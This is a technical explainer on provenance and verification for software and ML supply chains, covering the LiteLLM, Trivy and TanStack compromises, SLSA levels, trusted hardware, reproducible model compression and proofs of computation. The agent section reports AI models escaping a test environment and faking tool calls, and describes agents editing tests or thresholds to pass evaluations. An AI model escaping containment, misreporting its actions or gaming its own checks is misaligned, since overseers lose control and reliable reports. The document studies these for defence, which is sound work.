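A stolen credential connected Trivy to the bad LiteLLM package. Trivy was not a component of LiteLLM, so a bill of materials for the package would not have led back to Trivy. To trace the connection, an investigator has to start from a package with no corresponding build and identify the credential used to publish it, then the steps that could read that credential, and then the tools those steps ran. The record for M1 lists its tools but not which secrets they could read, so a company that wants to trace such a connection needs to record that too.

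Estimates of the exposure differ. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. The different windows explain most of the gap in download counts, and PyPI is the better authority on when it quarantined the files because it runs the servers.

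In the same count, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the compromised releases. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations took the latest version. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image lists exact versions of its dependencies. Aqua's commercial product was also unaffected. It has a separate build system with its own credentials, and new Trivy code enters it late and only after a security review.

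Waiting to install new releases is an easy defence in such cases. PyPI recommends setting installation tools to ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day wait would have kept out both bad versions of LiteLLM. It would also delay urgent fixes, so two common update tools skip the wait for security updates by default.

### Cutting off access

A compromised stage can damage any artifact its credentials allow it to write, and everything derived from it. If P1 can only read raw data, write cleaned data and sign preparation records, an intruder on P1 cannot impersonate the training cluster. If every stage shares one credential, the forward search has to start from every artifact the company has made.

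LiteLLM reorganised along these lines after March. It planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, and to replace stored credentials with short-lived ones. In October attackers got in again through a credential whose access was not limited by these divisions.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this attack to 27 May, when someone at the company put an experimental tool's master key into a public repository. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked that one. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token to get two engineers' tokens. Restrictions on approvals held up a change to the release repository until the attacker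 turned them off with the owner's token.

A release normally also needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. The owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. On 21 October the pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version.

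Deleting the exposed file in May did not change what the key could do; only revoking the key would have. Partial revocation isn't much better. Aqua replaced its credentials incompletely on 1 March, so the attackers could still publish on 19 March, and they published more malicious images on 22 March, after a second attempt at containment. In October, by contrast, LiteLLM removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began revoking every token on every internal system, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached.

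There is little time to locate a compromise and limit its spread. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. PyPI had already frozen the release, but users who had installed it had under three hours after the freeze to revoke the credentials it had stolen.

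The order of the steps can matter too. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes malware from the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of web-programming libraries. The malware tested its stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and deleted the user's home directory if the token had stopped working. A team that finds such malware should first disconnect the machine and remove the malware, then revoke the token immediately.

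After revoking a stolen signing key, a company can use the timestamps in a transparency log to keep accepting signatures made before the theft and discard later ones. If it doesn't know when the theft happened, it has to discard every signature made after the last date it is sure the key was safe. LiteLLM replaced the key for its container images two days after the October attack, and in November moved to signing without a stored key.

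### Rolling back, recalling and retraining

The previous version of a product is not always safe. If the company had also trained last month's version of S1 on D′, rolling back to it would achieve nothing. The team therefore has to check the ancestors of any version before rolling back to it.

LiteLLM ran similar checks in March before it told users which versions to trust. For each release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, staff downloaded the published file, computed its digest, scanned it for traces of the malware and compared its contents with the matching commit in the source repository. LiteLLM released no new versions for a week while outside investigators examined its systems and the team rebuilt its release pipeline from scratch, according to the notes for the next release, *v1.83.0* (2026).

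An attacker could also poison the old version that users would roll back to. Until July 2026, PyPI let a project add files to a release of any age, so an attacker with a stolen token could have done this. Willison notes that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no case of anyone exploiting the gap.

Recall is harder than rollback because it depends on finding copies. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned everyone who had fetched the affected images between 19 and 23 March that attackers might have their credentials. Removing the images from the site did not remove copies already on people's machines. LiteLLM's users could run scripts that downloaded the logs of every automated job from the day of the attack and searched them for the two bad version numbers. This form of forward tracing misses installations on laptops and any job whose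 log has expired. In the example company, the records directly list what to recall, and each checkpoint can then refuse D′ and its descendants by digest.

The team can then repair most software by installing a clean version, but a model has to be retrained. The rebuild should start at the origin and proceed downstream, because it can sometimes stop early. If the poison was in R, and running the cleaning script on the restored R produces exactly the same D as before, then the script had already removed the poison and no model needs retraining.

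Restarting from a saved copy of the weights can also save time. Training M1 took 8 hours 40 minutes. If the run first read a message from batch 6 after six hours and saved its weights just before, the team would have to repeat only the last 2 hours 40 minutes. But most training runs shuffle their data, so the first of a few hundred bad messages would turn up almost at once. Restarting this way saves time only when a run reads its data in a known order and somebody has recorded that order. A company that expects to need such repairs can instead train eight small models on one batch each and combine their answers. A bad batch then spoils only one of the eight, although each model learns from less data.

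The option that takes the least work is to train the affected model a little further so that it loses the bad behaviour, an approach called machine unlearning. Tests can show that M1 now handles the odd phrase correctly, but they can't rule out a second phrase planted by the attacker. The repaired model is also still a descendant of D′ in the graph, so a strict policy would still block it.

### Where to put the checkpoints

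The damage from a compromise depends on how much the company builds before a checkpoint detects it. Suppose the company makes two cleaned datasets from one raw dataset, R. It trains three models on each cleaned dataset, makes two compressed packages from each model, and runs five services on each package. R then has 80 descendants: 2 datasets, 6 models, 12 packages and 60 services.

Suppose someone alters one artifact after its maker has signed it. The table shows how many descendants the company has to rebuild, assuming a checkpoint compares every digest back to R and each stage finishes before the next one starts. The last column gives the average if the four alterations are equally likely.

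| Checkpoint before | R altered | One dataset altered | One model altered | One package altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stage | 80 | 39 | 12 | 5 | 34 |
| Preparation | 0 | 39 | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Training | 2 | 0 | 12 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Packaging | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Deployment | 20 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Training and deployment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The earliest checkpoint does worst of the four single ones, because it can't detect anything that happens after it. By this count, which treats restarting a service and retraining a model as equal work, the best place for a single checkpoint is just before packaging. If retraining a model takes 100 times as much work as rebuilding anything else, the average for a checkpoint before packaging rises to about 227 units, while the average for one before training stays at 4.75, because it prevents any model from being trained on altered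 data. A single checkpoint therefore belongs just before the stage that takes the most work to redo. That placement still leaves users exposed to altered models and packages, which a second checkpoint before deployment would catch.

A checkpoint before every stage would bring all four numbers to zero. Comparing digests and signatures that often is probably fast enough, since Spoczynski and colleagues measured 6% to 8% extra running time for a prototype that verifies inputs continuously and also uses special hardware. Companies have to choose where to put slower checks, such as a full test suite or a human review. No placement would help against the intruder on P1, because P1's false records match its poisoned data.

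## What if the stage that writes the record is itself compromised?

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript libraries. The whole episode lasted about six minutes, according to the project's security advisory, which the OSV vulnerability database reproduces as *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). Each version had a validly signed provenance record that named TanStack's repository, release job and main branch. The records were accurate because the attacker had published the packages by running code inside that job.

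When the stage that writes the record is compromised, the digests and signatures all pass verification, as with the intruder on P1 in the previous section.

The TanStack malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys from anyone who installed it, then added itself to other packages the victim maintained and republished them. It spread to more than 170 packages. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) lists Mistral AI's official Python client and guardrails-ai, which checks the outputs of language models, among the affected packages on PyPI. Mistral's source repository had no tag for the malicious version of its client, so a checkpoint that required a matching tag would have blocked it.

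OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malware ran on two employees' devices and took credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no sign of misuse but replaced the certificates, and gave Mac users about a month to update before it revoked the old Mac certificate. It had been introducing settings that would have blocked the download, including a minimum age for new packages, but hadn't yet applied them to those two devices.

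### A stranger's code in the release job

The attack combined three known weaknesses, according to SLSA and to the summary of TanStack's own account in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*:

1. The day before, the attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to the code, as any stranger can. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the stranger's code with the project's own permissions.
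2. That code altered files in the project's build cache, which GitHub shared between jobs that strangers could trigger and the job that makes releases.
3. The next day the maintainers accepted some unrelated changes, which started the release job. It restored the altered files from the cache and ran them during its tests. The malware read the job's login token from memory and published the packages directly, bypassing the job's own publishing step.

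Nobody stole an npm password or edited the release job. The 2024 attack on Ultralytics also went through a poisoned build cache.

The same thing could happen to a model. Suppose `training-cluster-1` avoids processing the same data twice by keeping prepared copies of datasets in a shared cache that any experiment on the cluster can write to. If somebody replaces the prepared copy of D, the run that produces M1 reads the replacement while its record lists the digest of D, and every check still passes. Filing the copy under the digest of D wouldn't help by itself, because an attacker could store altered data under that same name, as TanStack's attacker did with the name that the release job would look up. The cluster has to keep untrusted runs from writing to the cache, or the training run has to hash the data it reads and compare the result with a signed value.

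Outside researchers noticed the compromised TanStack packages within about 20 minutes, but the project's own alerts had not detected them. TanStack has said the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

### Level 2 or Level 3?

The SLSA project said that npm's built-in provenance meets only Build Level 2. It was replying to several reports that the malicious packages had provenance at Level 3, the highest SLSA build level, which would have meant that even that level had failed. In one alert, CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency response team, called them the first malicious npm packages with valid "SLSA Build Level 3" provenance.

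| Build level | What the builder has to do | What this stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce a provenance record, signed or not | Honest mistakes, since anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | Run the build on a hosted platform that signs the record | Impostor packages built from some other repository |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from each other and keep signing keys away from the build steps | One build tampering with another, or forging its own record |

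SLSA is right that a level describes the platform that made the record, and that a valid signature doesn't raise it. A Level 3 platform must not let a build plant false entries in another build's cache, reach the platform's secrets, or influence the environment of the next build. All three happened in the TanStack attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but anyone can compare the attack with those rules.

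The mistake is easy to make because a verifier can't tell the level from a signature. In SLSA's example, a security engineer studies a build platform, decides which level it meets, and from then on trusts the platform's key up to that level. The study is the difficult part, and a company that skips it is relying on someone else's description of the platform.

Level 2 is still useful because an attacker who registers a lookalike package can't produce provenance from the real repository. But the consumer has to trust every developer who can influence the build, whereas at Level 3 the consumer trusts the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared build procedure instead of writing their own. The consumer then has to trust whoever controls that procedure, which is an improvement mainly because fewer people control it.

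Level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache, but it wouldn't have fixed the job that ran strangers' code, which is outside SLSA's scope. An attacker with that foothold could have tried something else, such as stealing other credentials. A stricter policy on the records wouldn't have helped either, because the builder, repository and branch were all the expected ones. SLSA does note a clue outside the records, which is that both runs that published malicious packages failed because of the broken tests. An alert for packages published by a failed run would have caught them within minutes, but it wouldn't have caught a more careful attacker who left the tests working.

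*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes changes that GitHub made over the following months to disrupt such attacks. Compromised packages with valid provenance still appear, however. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK linked a further campaign to one such npm package.

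### Keeping the key away from the work

A build step runs a lot of code its owner didn't write, including libraries, their installation scripts and their tests. If the step can access a signing credential, so can all of that code. Short-lived credentials don't solve this. TanStack's token was short-lived, but the malware needed it for only a few minutes.

Model signing can have the same weakness. In the Sigstore arrangement described earlier, the training job itself obtains the certificate to sign M1. Any library that the training script imports runs in that job and could sign different weights under the job's name. A safer design splits the work:

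```
training job               recorder
------------               --------
reads D, runs script       holds the signing credential
writes M1           --->   hashes D, script and M1
no credential              writes and signs the record
```

The recorder never runs the training script, and the training job can't write to the recorder. A compromised script can still produce bad weights, and the recorder will sign their digest. But the script can't get itself recorded as a different script, sign anything as another job, or alter what the recorder writes about later runs, so an investigator can trust the records enough to search them.

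A cluster administrator, or an intruder with the same privileges, can still read the recorder's memory and take the key.

### A processor that vouches for its software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which software ran. Current versions from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host system never has, so an administrator can shut the machine down but can't read its memory or change it undetected.

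The signed statement depends on a *measurement*, which the processor computes as the virtual machine starts. Arko and Asad describe the rule. Each component *cᵢ* that loads updates a running value *m*:

*mᵢ* = H(*mᵢ*₋₁ ‖ H(*cᵢ*))

where ‖ joins two strings. The components include the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up options and the disk image. Nobody can reverse a step, so the final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. The start-up options matter because one of them could turn off a security feature without changing any file.

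On request, the processor puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer certifies that key. A verifier who knows the measurement of the approved software can therefore tell whether a remote machine is running that software, without trusting the machine's owner.

If P1 had worked this way, changing the cleaning software on the disk image would have changed the measurement, and administrator access to the host would not have given the intruder access to the memory. The intruder would have needed a flaw in the approved software or in the chip.

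### Atlas in six steps

Atlas, the design by Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs, applies this to the whole lifecycle. Its main suspects are the company that rents out the computers and the hub that stores the files. For the training of M1, it would work as follows:

1. Software called the attestation client hashes every input as it arrives, including D, the training code and the configuration, and later hashes M1.
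2. The training runs inside a TEE. The client checks the environment before the run starts, then follows changes to the weights and settings while it continues.
3. At the end, the client writes down what happened and signs it, along with all the digests, using a key generated inside the TEE.
4. The signed record includes the hash of the record for each input, which gives the same kind of chain that linked A(M1) to A(D) earlier.
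5. The record goes into a transparency log, which also holds the known good digests of artifacts and system components. Each pipeline can have its own Merkle tree, with the root of the previous tree built into the next. A lifecycle that feeds back into itself then doesn't need one ever-growing tree.
6. Before the next stage accepts M1, a verification service checks the signatures and digests, then the TEE's evidence about the run, then the chain of earlier records as far back as the policy requires.

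An ordinary signed record lacks the second and third steps, which would let a customer confirm that a rented cluster ran the whole agreed training program.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype on Intel's TEE and Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning pipelines. They tested it by fine-tuning a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance and was built on models of about two billion weights. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mostly because of writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching earlier results cut it by up to half.

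Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and plan fuller ones. The models are small, and the security evaluation is based on the design, with no reported attempt to break the prototype. For convenience, the prototype also puts the verification service in the same component as the attestation client. That would be a poor choice in a real deployment, because a fault in the component could affect both the evidence and the check on it. The overhead figure is at least plausible, since an earlier study they cite, by Chrapek and others, found an overhead below 10% for models like Llama 2 in Intel's TEEs.

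### A record with no key to steal

Kettle, the system that Arko and Asad describe, does this for software builds, and handles the signing key more neatly. A client sends the host a reference to the source code and a random number. The host starts a fresh virtual machine in a TEE, which fetches the source and its dependencies, checks their digests, runs the build, and writes a provenance record *P* in SLSA's format. It then asks the processor for a report:

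```
report:  measurement of the virtual machine
         SHA-256(P)
         the client's random number
signed:  by the processor's own key
```

The processor's signature covers the hash of *P*, so it serves as the signature on the record. The virtual machine has no signing key for malware to find. The random number stops the host from passing off an old report as a new one. The verifier checks one signature and makes a few comparisons, without repeating the build. This would be an advantage for a model, because repeating a training run often gives different weights.

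A verifier still needs to know which measurement belongs to the genuine Kettle. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's disk image from public source code and get the same bytes, and therefore the same measurement, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a distributor to supply it. A customer can also check the measurement before sending any source code, then send the code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, where the host can't see it.

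Kettle would have blocked the route used against TanStack, because each build gets a new virtual machine with nothing left over from the last one. But the project's code and the software that writes the record run in the same virtual machine, and isolation between them is only planned. A malicious build script that took control of the machine could presumably replace *P* with a false record and have the processor sign it. The measurement wouldn't reveal the replacement, because it covers only what loaded at the start. Arko and Asad point to an earlier design, by Hugenroth and others in 2025, that runs the build in an inner sandbox to guard against this.

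Neither system can judge intentions. If the source code contains a backdoor, Kettle produces an impeccable record of building it.

### Graphics processors and people with screwdrivers

Intel's and AMD's TEEs protect the main processor and its memory, but most training happens on graphics processors. Spoczynski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attestation was still difficult to support on these chips, and Atlas protects data only on its way to and from them.

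Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, already counted Nvidia among the makers of TEEs. Nvidia's H100 and its later data-centre chips can encrypt their traffic with the main processor and sign a report about their own firmware. A verifier then has to check the main processor's report and the graphics chip's report, and confirm that they belong to the same job. A large training run uses thousands of graphics processors spread over many machines, but Atlas leaves the coordination of several TEEs to future work.

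Physical access is a more basic problem. Atlas and Kettle both exclude physical attacks from their threat models. This is awkward for Atlas because the main potential attacker it considers is the company that rents out the computers, which keeps them in its own building.

Such attacks no longer need a well-equipped laboratory. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham demonstrated Battering RAM, which defeats Intel's and AMD's protections with a device that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and an older type of memory. The same year, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, a similar attack that works with current memory and costs under $1,000. The team extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a report about software that never ran in a TEE, and the team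 showed that this undermines Nvidia's attestation too.

A TEE report is therefore good evidence against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who never touches the hardware. It is much weaker against the hardware's owner. A customer who worries about the owner should ask where the chips are and who can open the cabinets, and no measurement answers that. (Mathematical proofs of a computation need no trusted hardware, but have costs of their own.)

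Researchers also keep finding flaws in TEE firmware, and programs on the same chip can sometimes infer secrets from timing. A policy should therefore require a recent firmware version, which the attestation report includes.

### When an AI agent does the work

AI agents now carry out many of the steps that these records describe. If an agent rewrites the company's cleaning script, the commit shows which lines changed, but not which model changed them, what it had read beforehand, or whether a malicious web page had given it instructions. Once the session ends, the company can't ask the agent about the change as it could ask a human employee.

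Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record for this, in the same in-toto format as the record for M1. Its subject is the outcome, here the new commit:

| Part of the record | For the new cleaning script |
|---|---|
| Harness | Name and version of the program that ran the agent and gave it tools |
| Model | The model requested and the model actually used, where known |
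| Session logs | Location and digest of each log, with prompts, replies and tool calls |
| Tools | Every tool the agent used, with its version if known |
| Context | Guidelines and policies the agent received |
| People | The accountable owner and any reviewers |
| Result | How the work ended, with start and end times |

Recording both the model requested and the model used is useful because a provider may route a general name to a different version next week. The record also supports the forward search from the previous section. If a tool turns out to be malicious, the company can look up every session that used it, then every commit those sessions affected.

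The agent must not be able to write this record. Kainan and Hershman put the signing key and the log store outside the reach of any tool the agent can call, and the checkpoint outside the agent's environment. In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an independent review found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

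A collector outside the agent can still miss calls, because it records only those that pass through it. An agent that finds another route leaves no trace there, so the checkpoint has to fail closed. Some questions also need judgement, such as whether the agent stuck to its task. Kainan and Hershman suggest having another model read the logs and sign its own verdict. That model can be wrong, and the agent might be able to influence it because the logs contain text the agent wrote. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of their system but report no results from running it.

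### Letting the candidate mark its own exam

The risk is greatest at evaluation. If the agent that trained M1 can also edit the test set, change `metrics.py` or use the evaluation team's key, a signed score of 93% is little evidence that M1 performs well. The agent could tamper with the evaluation without bad intentions, because if it is told to get M1 past 90%, it may find that editing the threshold is the quickest way.

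Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, offers a rule for limiting what any source of evidence can establish. Every source has a profile, which someone else maintains, listing the properties it is competent to vouch for. For a piece of evidence *e*:

trusted(*e*) = claimed(*e*) ∩ profile(source of *e*)

Suppose a release needs a passing score and a person's approval. The test software sends a report containing both, but the software's profile covers only scores. Taking the intersection of the report and the profile keeps the score and drops the approval, which must then come from another source. Koch's strict version rejects the whole report, because a source that claims something outside its profile is either faulty or dishonest.

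A claim also fails if any relevant evidence contradicts it, however many passes there are. Without this rule, an agent could repeat a noisy test and submit only a passing result. If a bad model has a one-in-ten chance of passing, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The rule works only if something outside the agent's control records the failed attempts.

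Koch also fixes the requirements, pass criteria and policy before verification begins, and keeps them where the candidate can't write. For M1, the training agent would hand over only a digest. A separate job with its own credentials would fetch the weights it identifies, run the approved test code on a test set that the agent can neither edit nor read, and sign the result. If the agent could read the test set, it could train on the answers. If the model under test can itself use tools, the scoring has to happen on a machine that those tools can't reach.

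Having a second session of the same model review the work does not replace this separation. Koch grants that a fresh session may be less biased towards the first one's conclusions, but it doesn't provide organisational independence. Two copies of one model are also likely to miss the same problems, and whoever controls the first session may control the second. Koch's framework has passed tests of its own rules on prepared scenarios, but he does not claim it has made any real release safer.

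## Can a later stage verify earlier work by repeating it or by a mathematical proof?

The engineer who compresses M1 signs a record with the digests of M1 and Q1. If the engineer, or an intruder on the engineer's machine, alters some weights during compression, the record can still name M1 as the input and give the correct digest of the altered Q1. The signature proves who released Q1, but not that compressing M1 gives Q1. The problem is worse with public models, because whoever compresses a model usually has no connection with the people who trained and signed it.

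A later stage can check the engineer's work by *re-derivation*, which means repeating the compression from the recorded inputs and comparing digests. This already works for ordinary software. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, are byte-for-byte identical when somebody else builds them.

### 198 popular models and no complete record

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether an outsider could re-derive the compressed models that people download. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Two had no weight files, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to re-derive the compressed file bit for bit.

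Part of the reason is that GGUF has no field for the compiler or processor type, so no repository could have passed based on the file's metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards (the descriptions that publishers write). Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting. Up to 148 of the repositories had their full-precision weights and other input data available somewhere and lacked only a record of how the publisher had built and run the tool.

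To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to re-derive eight files from four of the better-documented repositories, half of them compressed to about 4 bits per weight and half to 8. With only the inputs and settings that the model cards disclosed, one of the eight matched. They then supplied two settings that the cards left out:

- **The precision of each tensor.** A tensor is one of the tables of numbers that make up a model. The name of a compression type stands for a standard mix of precisions, and the publisher had often used a different mix.
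- **The arithmetic setting.** A compiler may or may not combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation.

With both, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs. The file that failed on both processor types came from an older llama.cpp release, which is compiled for the exact processor of the machine it is built on. The other two arm64 failures were harmless. In each file, a single tensor differed because blocks of zeros were stored as different bytes that represent the same numbers.

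All four repositories belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most, so the trial is better evidence about causes than about how many files an outsider could re-derive. A checker can also guess the missing settings and retry until the digests match, which would have worked for at least three of the 198.

### Why honest results differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. Some processors can multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. With two significant digits, the difference looks like this:

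```
separate:  1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, rounded to 1.2
           1.2 − 1.2 = 0
combined:  1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 = 0.01
```

When llama.cpp compresses weights, it divides them into small blocks, tries several scales for each block, and keeps the one with the smallest error. If two scales are nearly tied, a rounding difference between the two computers can change which scale is kept, and with it the stored codes, even though neither computer has made a mistake.

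Liu and Tsai found that the default x86 and arm64 versions of llama.cpp produced different files from identical weights for three of the four compression types they compared. Repeated runs of one version on one machine always produced identical files. A compiler option that forbids the combined operation made the files match across the two processors for all four types. The option raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which was within the measurement error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this option the default.

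The option isn't enough when the publisher guided the compression with an *importance matrix*, as many do. This file records statistics on which weights matter most, and publishers compute it by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical error was only 0.0055%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to supply the original matrix.

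### What tampering can hide in the difference

If repeating a step honestly can give different results, a dishonest engineer can blame a mismatch on the compiler. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering this excuse could hide in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Legitimately changing an arithmetic setting altered 0.22% of the weights and moved a typical affected weight by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a 4-bit code by one step moved a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far. A statistical test can therefore detect a large number of random edits.

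But a checker who doesn't know the engineer's set-up has to allow for several kinds of honest difference, which could let about two million random edits go unnoticed. An attacker who chooses the edits carefully needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the weights for a single word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the changes. The same method could presumably make Q1 accept an occasional phrase. An exact comparison of digests would reveal even one altered weight, if honest rebuilds all produce the same bytes.

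For that comparison to work, the engineer's signed manifest for Q1 has to bind:

- the digest of M1
- the precision of every tensor
- the digest of the importance matrix
- the tool's release, the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic setting
- the tokenizer and other parts that aren't weights.

SLSA's provenance format can record all of these but doesn't require them. Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders repeat the work and publish signed results in a transparency log, so that not every user has to repeat it. A match verifies only the compression step, since a faithfully compressed copy of a harmful M1 is also harmful.

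Rebuilding a random sample of Q1 instead of the whole file is tempting but ineffective. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks, a checker who rebuilds *k* of them at random finds the tampering with probability

*P* ≈ 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*)

A model of seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are bad, the checker has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. If only one is bad, the checker has to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance.

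### Repeating a training run

Compressing the weights takes an ordinary processor, but training M1 took 8 hours and 40 minutes on a cluster, and the largest models take months on thousands of graphics processors. Few checkers have the resources to repeat that. Runs on graphics processors also differ in rounding, even when the random seeds are recorded. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so one early difference can affect everything after it.

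Repeating only parts of the run takes less computation. In the scheme that Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer logs the dataset, the weights at regular intervals, and which data points the run used in each interval. The checker loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training up to the next set, and measures the distance between the result and the logged weights. The segment passes if the distance is below a threshold δ, which must be large enough to allow for hardware noise.

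*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports experiments in which checking 50 of 1,000 segments took 6.1% of the training time. If every fake segment fails when repeated, a trainer who faked 100 of the 1,000 would almost certainly be caught, but one who faked ten would pass about 60% of the time.

Faked segments can pass the check because δ leaves room for forgery. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presents an attack that passes using fewer resources than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes a thief who has the finished weights, trains honestly for a few steps, then covers the remaining distance to those weights in a single step with specially made data. The resulting log makes it look as if the thief trained the model.

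*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines repeating a few segments of training with running tests that need less compute on every segment. The tests check for sudden jumps in the model's error on held-out data and unusually large changes in the weights, among other things. Together, these methods dealt with every attack published by then, but they may not deal with later ones.

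These checks are probably better at catching a trainer who skipped the work than one who changed a little of the data. If someone trains M1 on the altered batch 6 but logs the clean version, a few hundred messages may move the weights by less than δ, and the segment would then pass the check.

### Proving a computation

Anyone who repeats a training segment needs the weights and the data, and many companies won't hand those over. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that M1 produced a certain answer, the company would proceed as follows:

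1. It publishes a *commitment* to M1, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It expresses the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers.
3. It computes a proof that some set of weights fits both the commitment and the equations, for this question and this answer.
4. A customer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer, without seeing the weights.

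Checking a result can be much faster than computing it because a random test exposes errors. Suppose the company claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The customer picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares *Cr* with *A*(*Br*). This takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*, and if *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Real proof systems apply similar random tests to polynomials and use commitments so that the customer doesn't need to hold the tables.

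*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that does arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so a larger sum wraps round to a small number, like the hours on a clock. Sable sets strict limits on every value, because without them a company could prove a false calculation that happens to be right after wrapping.

What a proof establishes depends on the calculation it covers:

| Proof of | What it shows | What it can hide | What it leaves open |
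|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | The committed model gave this answer | Weights | How the company made the weights |
| Evaluation | The committed model gets this score on these tests | Weights | Behaviour on other inputs |
| Training | This procedure, run on the committed data, gave the committed weights | Weights and data | Whether the data were sound |

In most systems the model's architecture is public, because the equations follow from it.

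### The largest models so far

Inference proofs have advanced fastest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are used for each token (a word or piece of a word).

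In the evaluation method that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *zkLLMPoT*, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer can't prepare the model for them. The paper also compares systems for proving training, including Kaizen and ZKAudit.

| System | What it proves | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Inference | 400 billion | About 111 tokens per second |
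| Sable | Inference | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | Evaluation | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Kaizen | Training | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| ZKAudit | Training | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |

These times aren't directly comparable. FlashProve reaches its speed on batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes. By default, each proof covers only the next token after the text. Sable covers a whole reply, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. The zkLLMPoT figure is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, and Liang and colleagues have not reported a timed proof of a complete evaluation.

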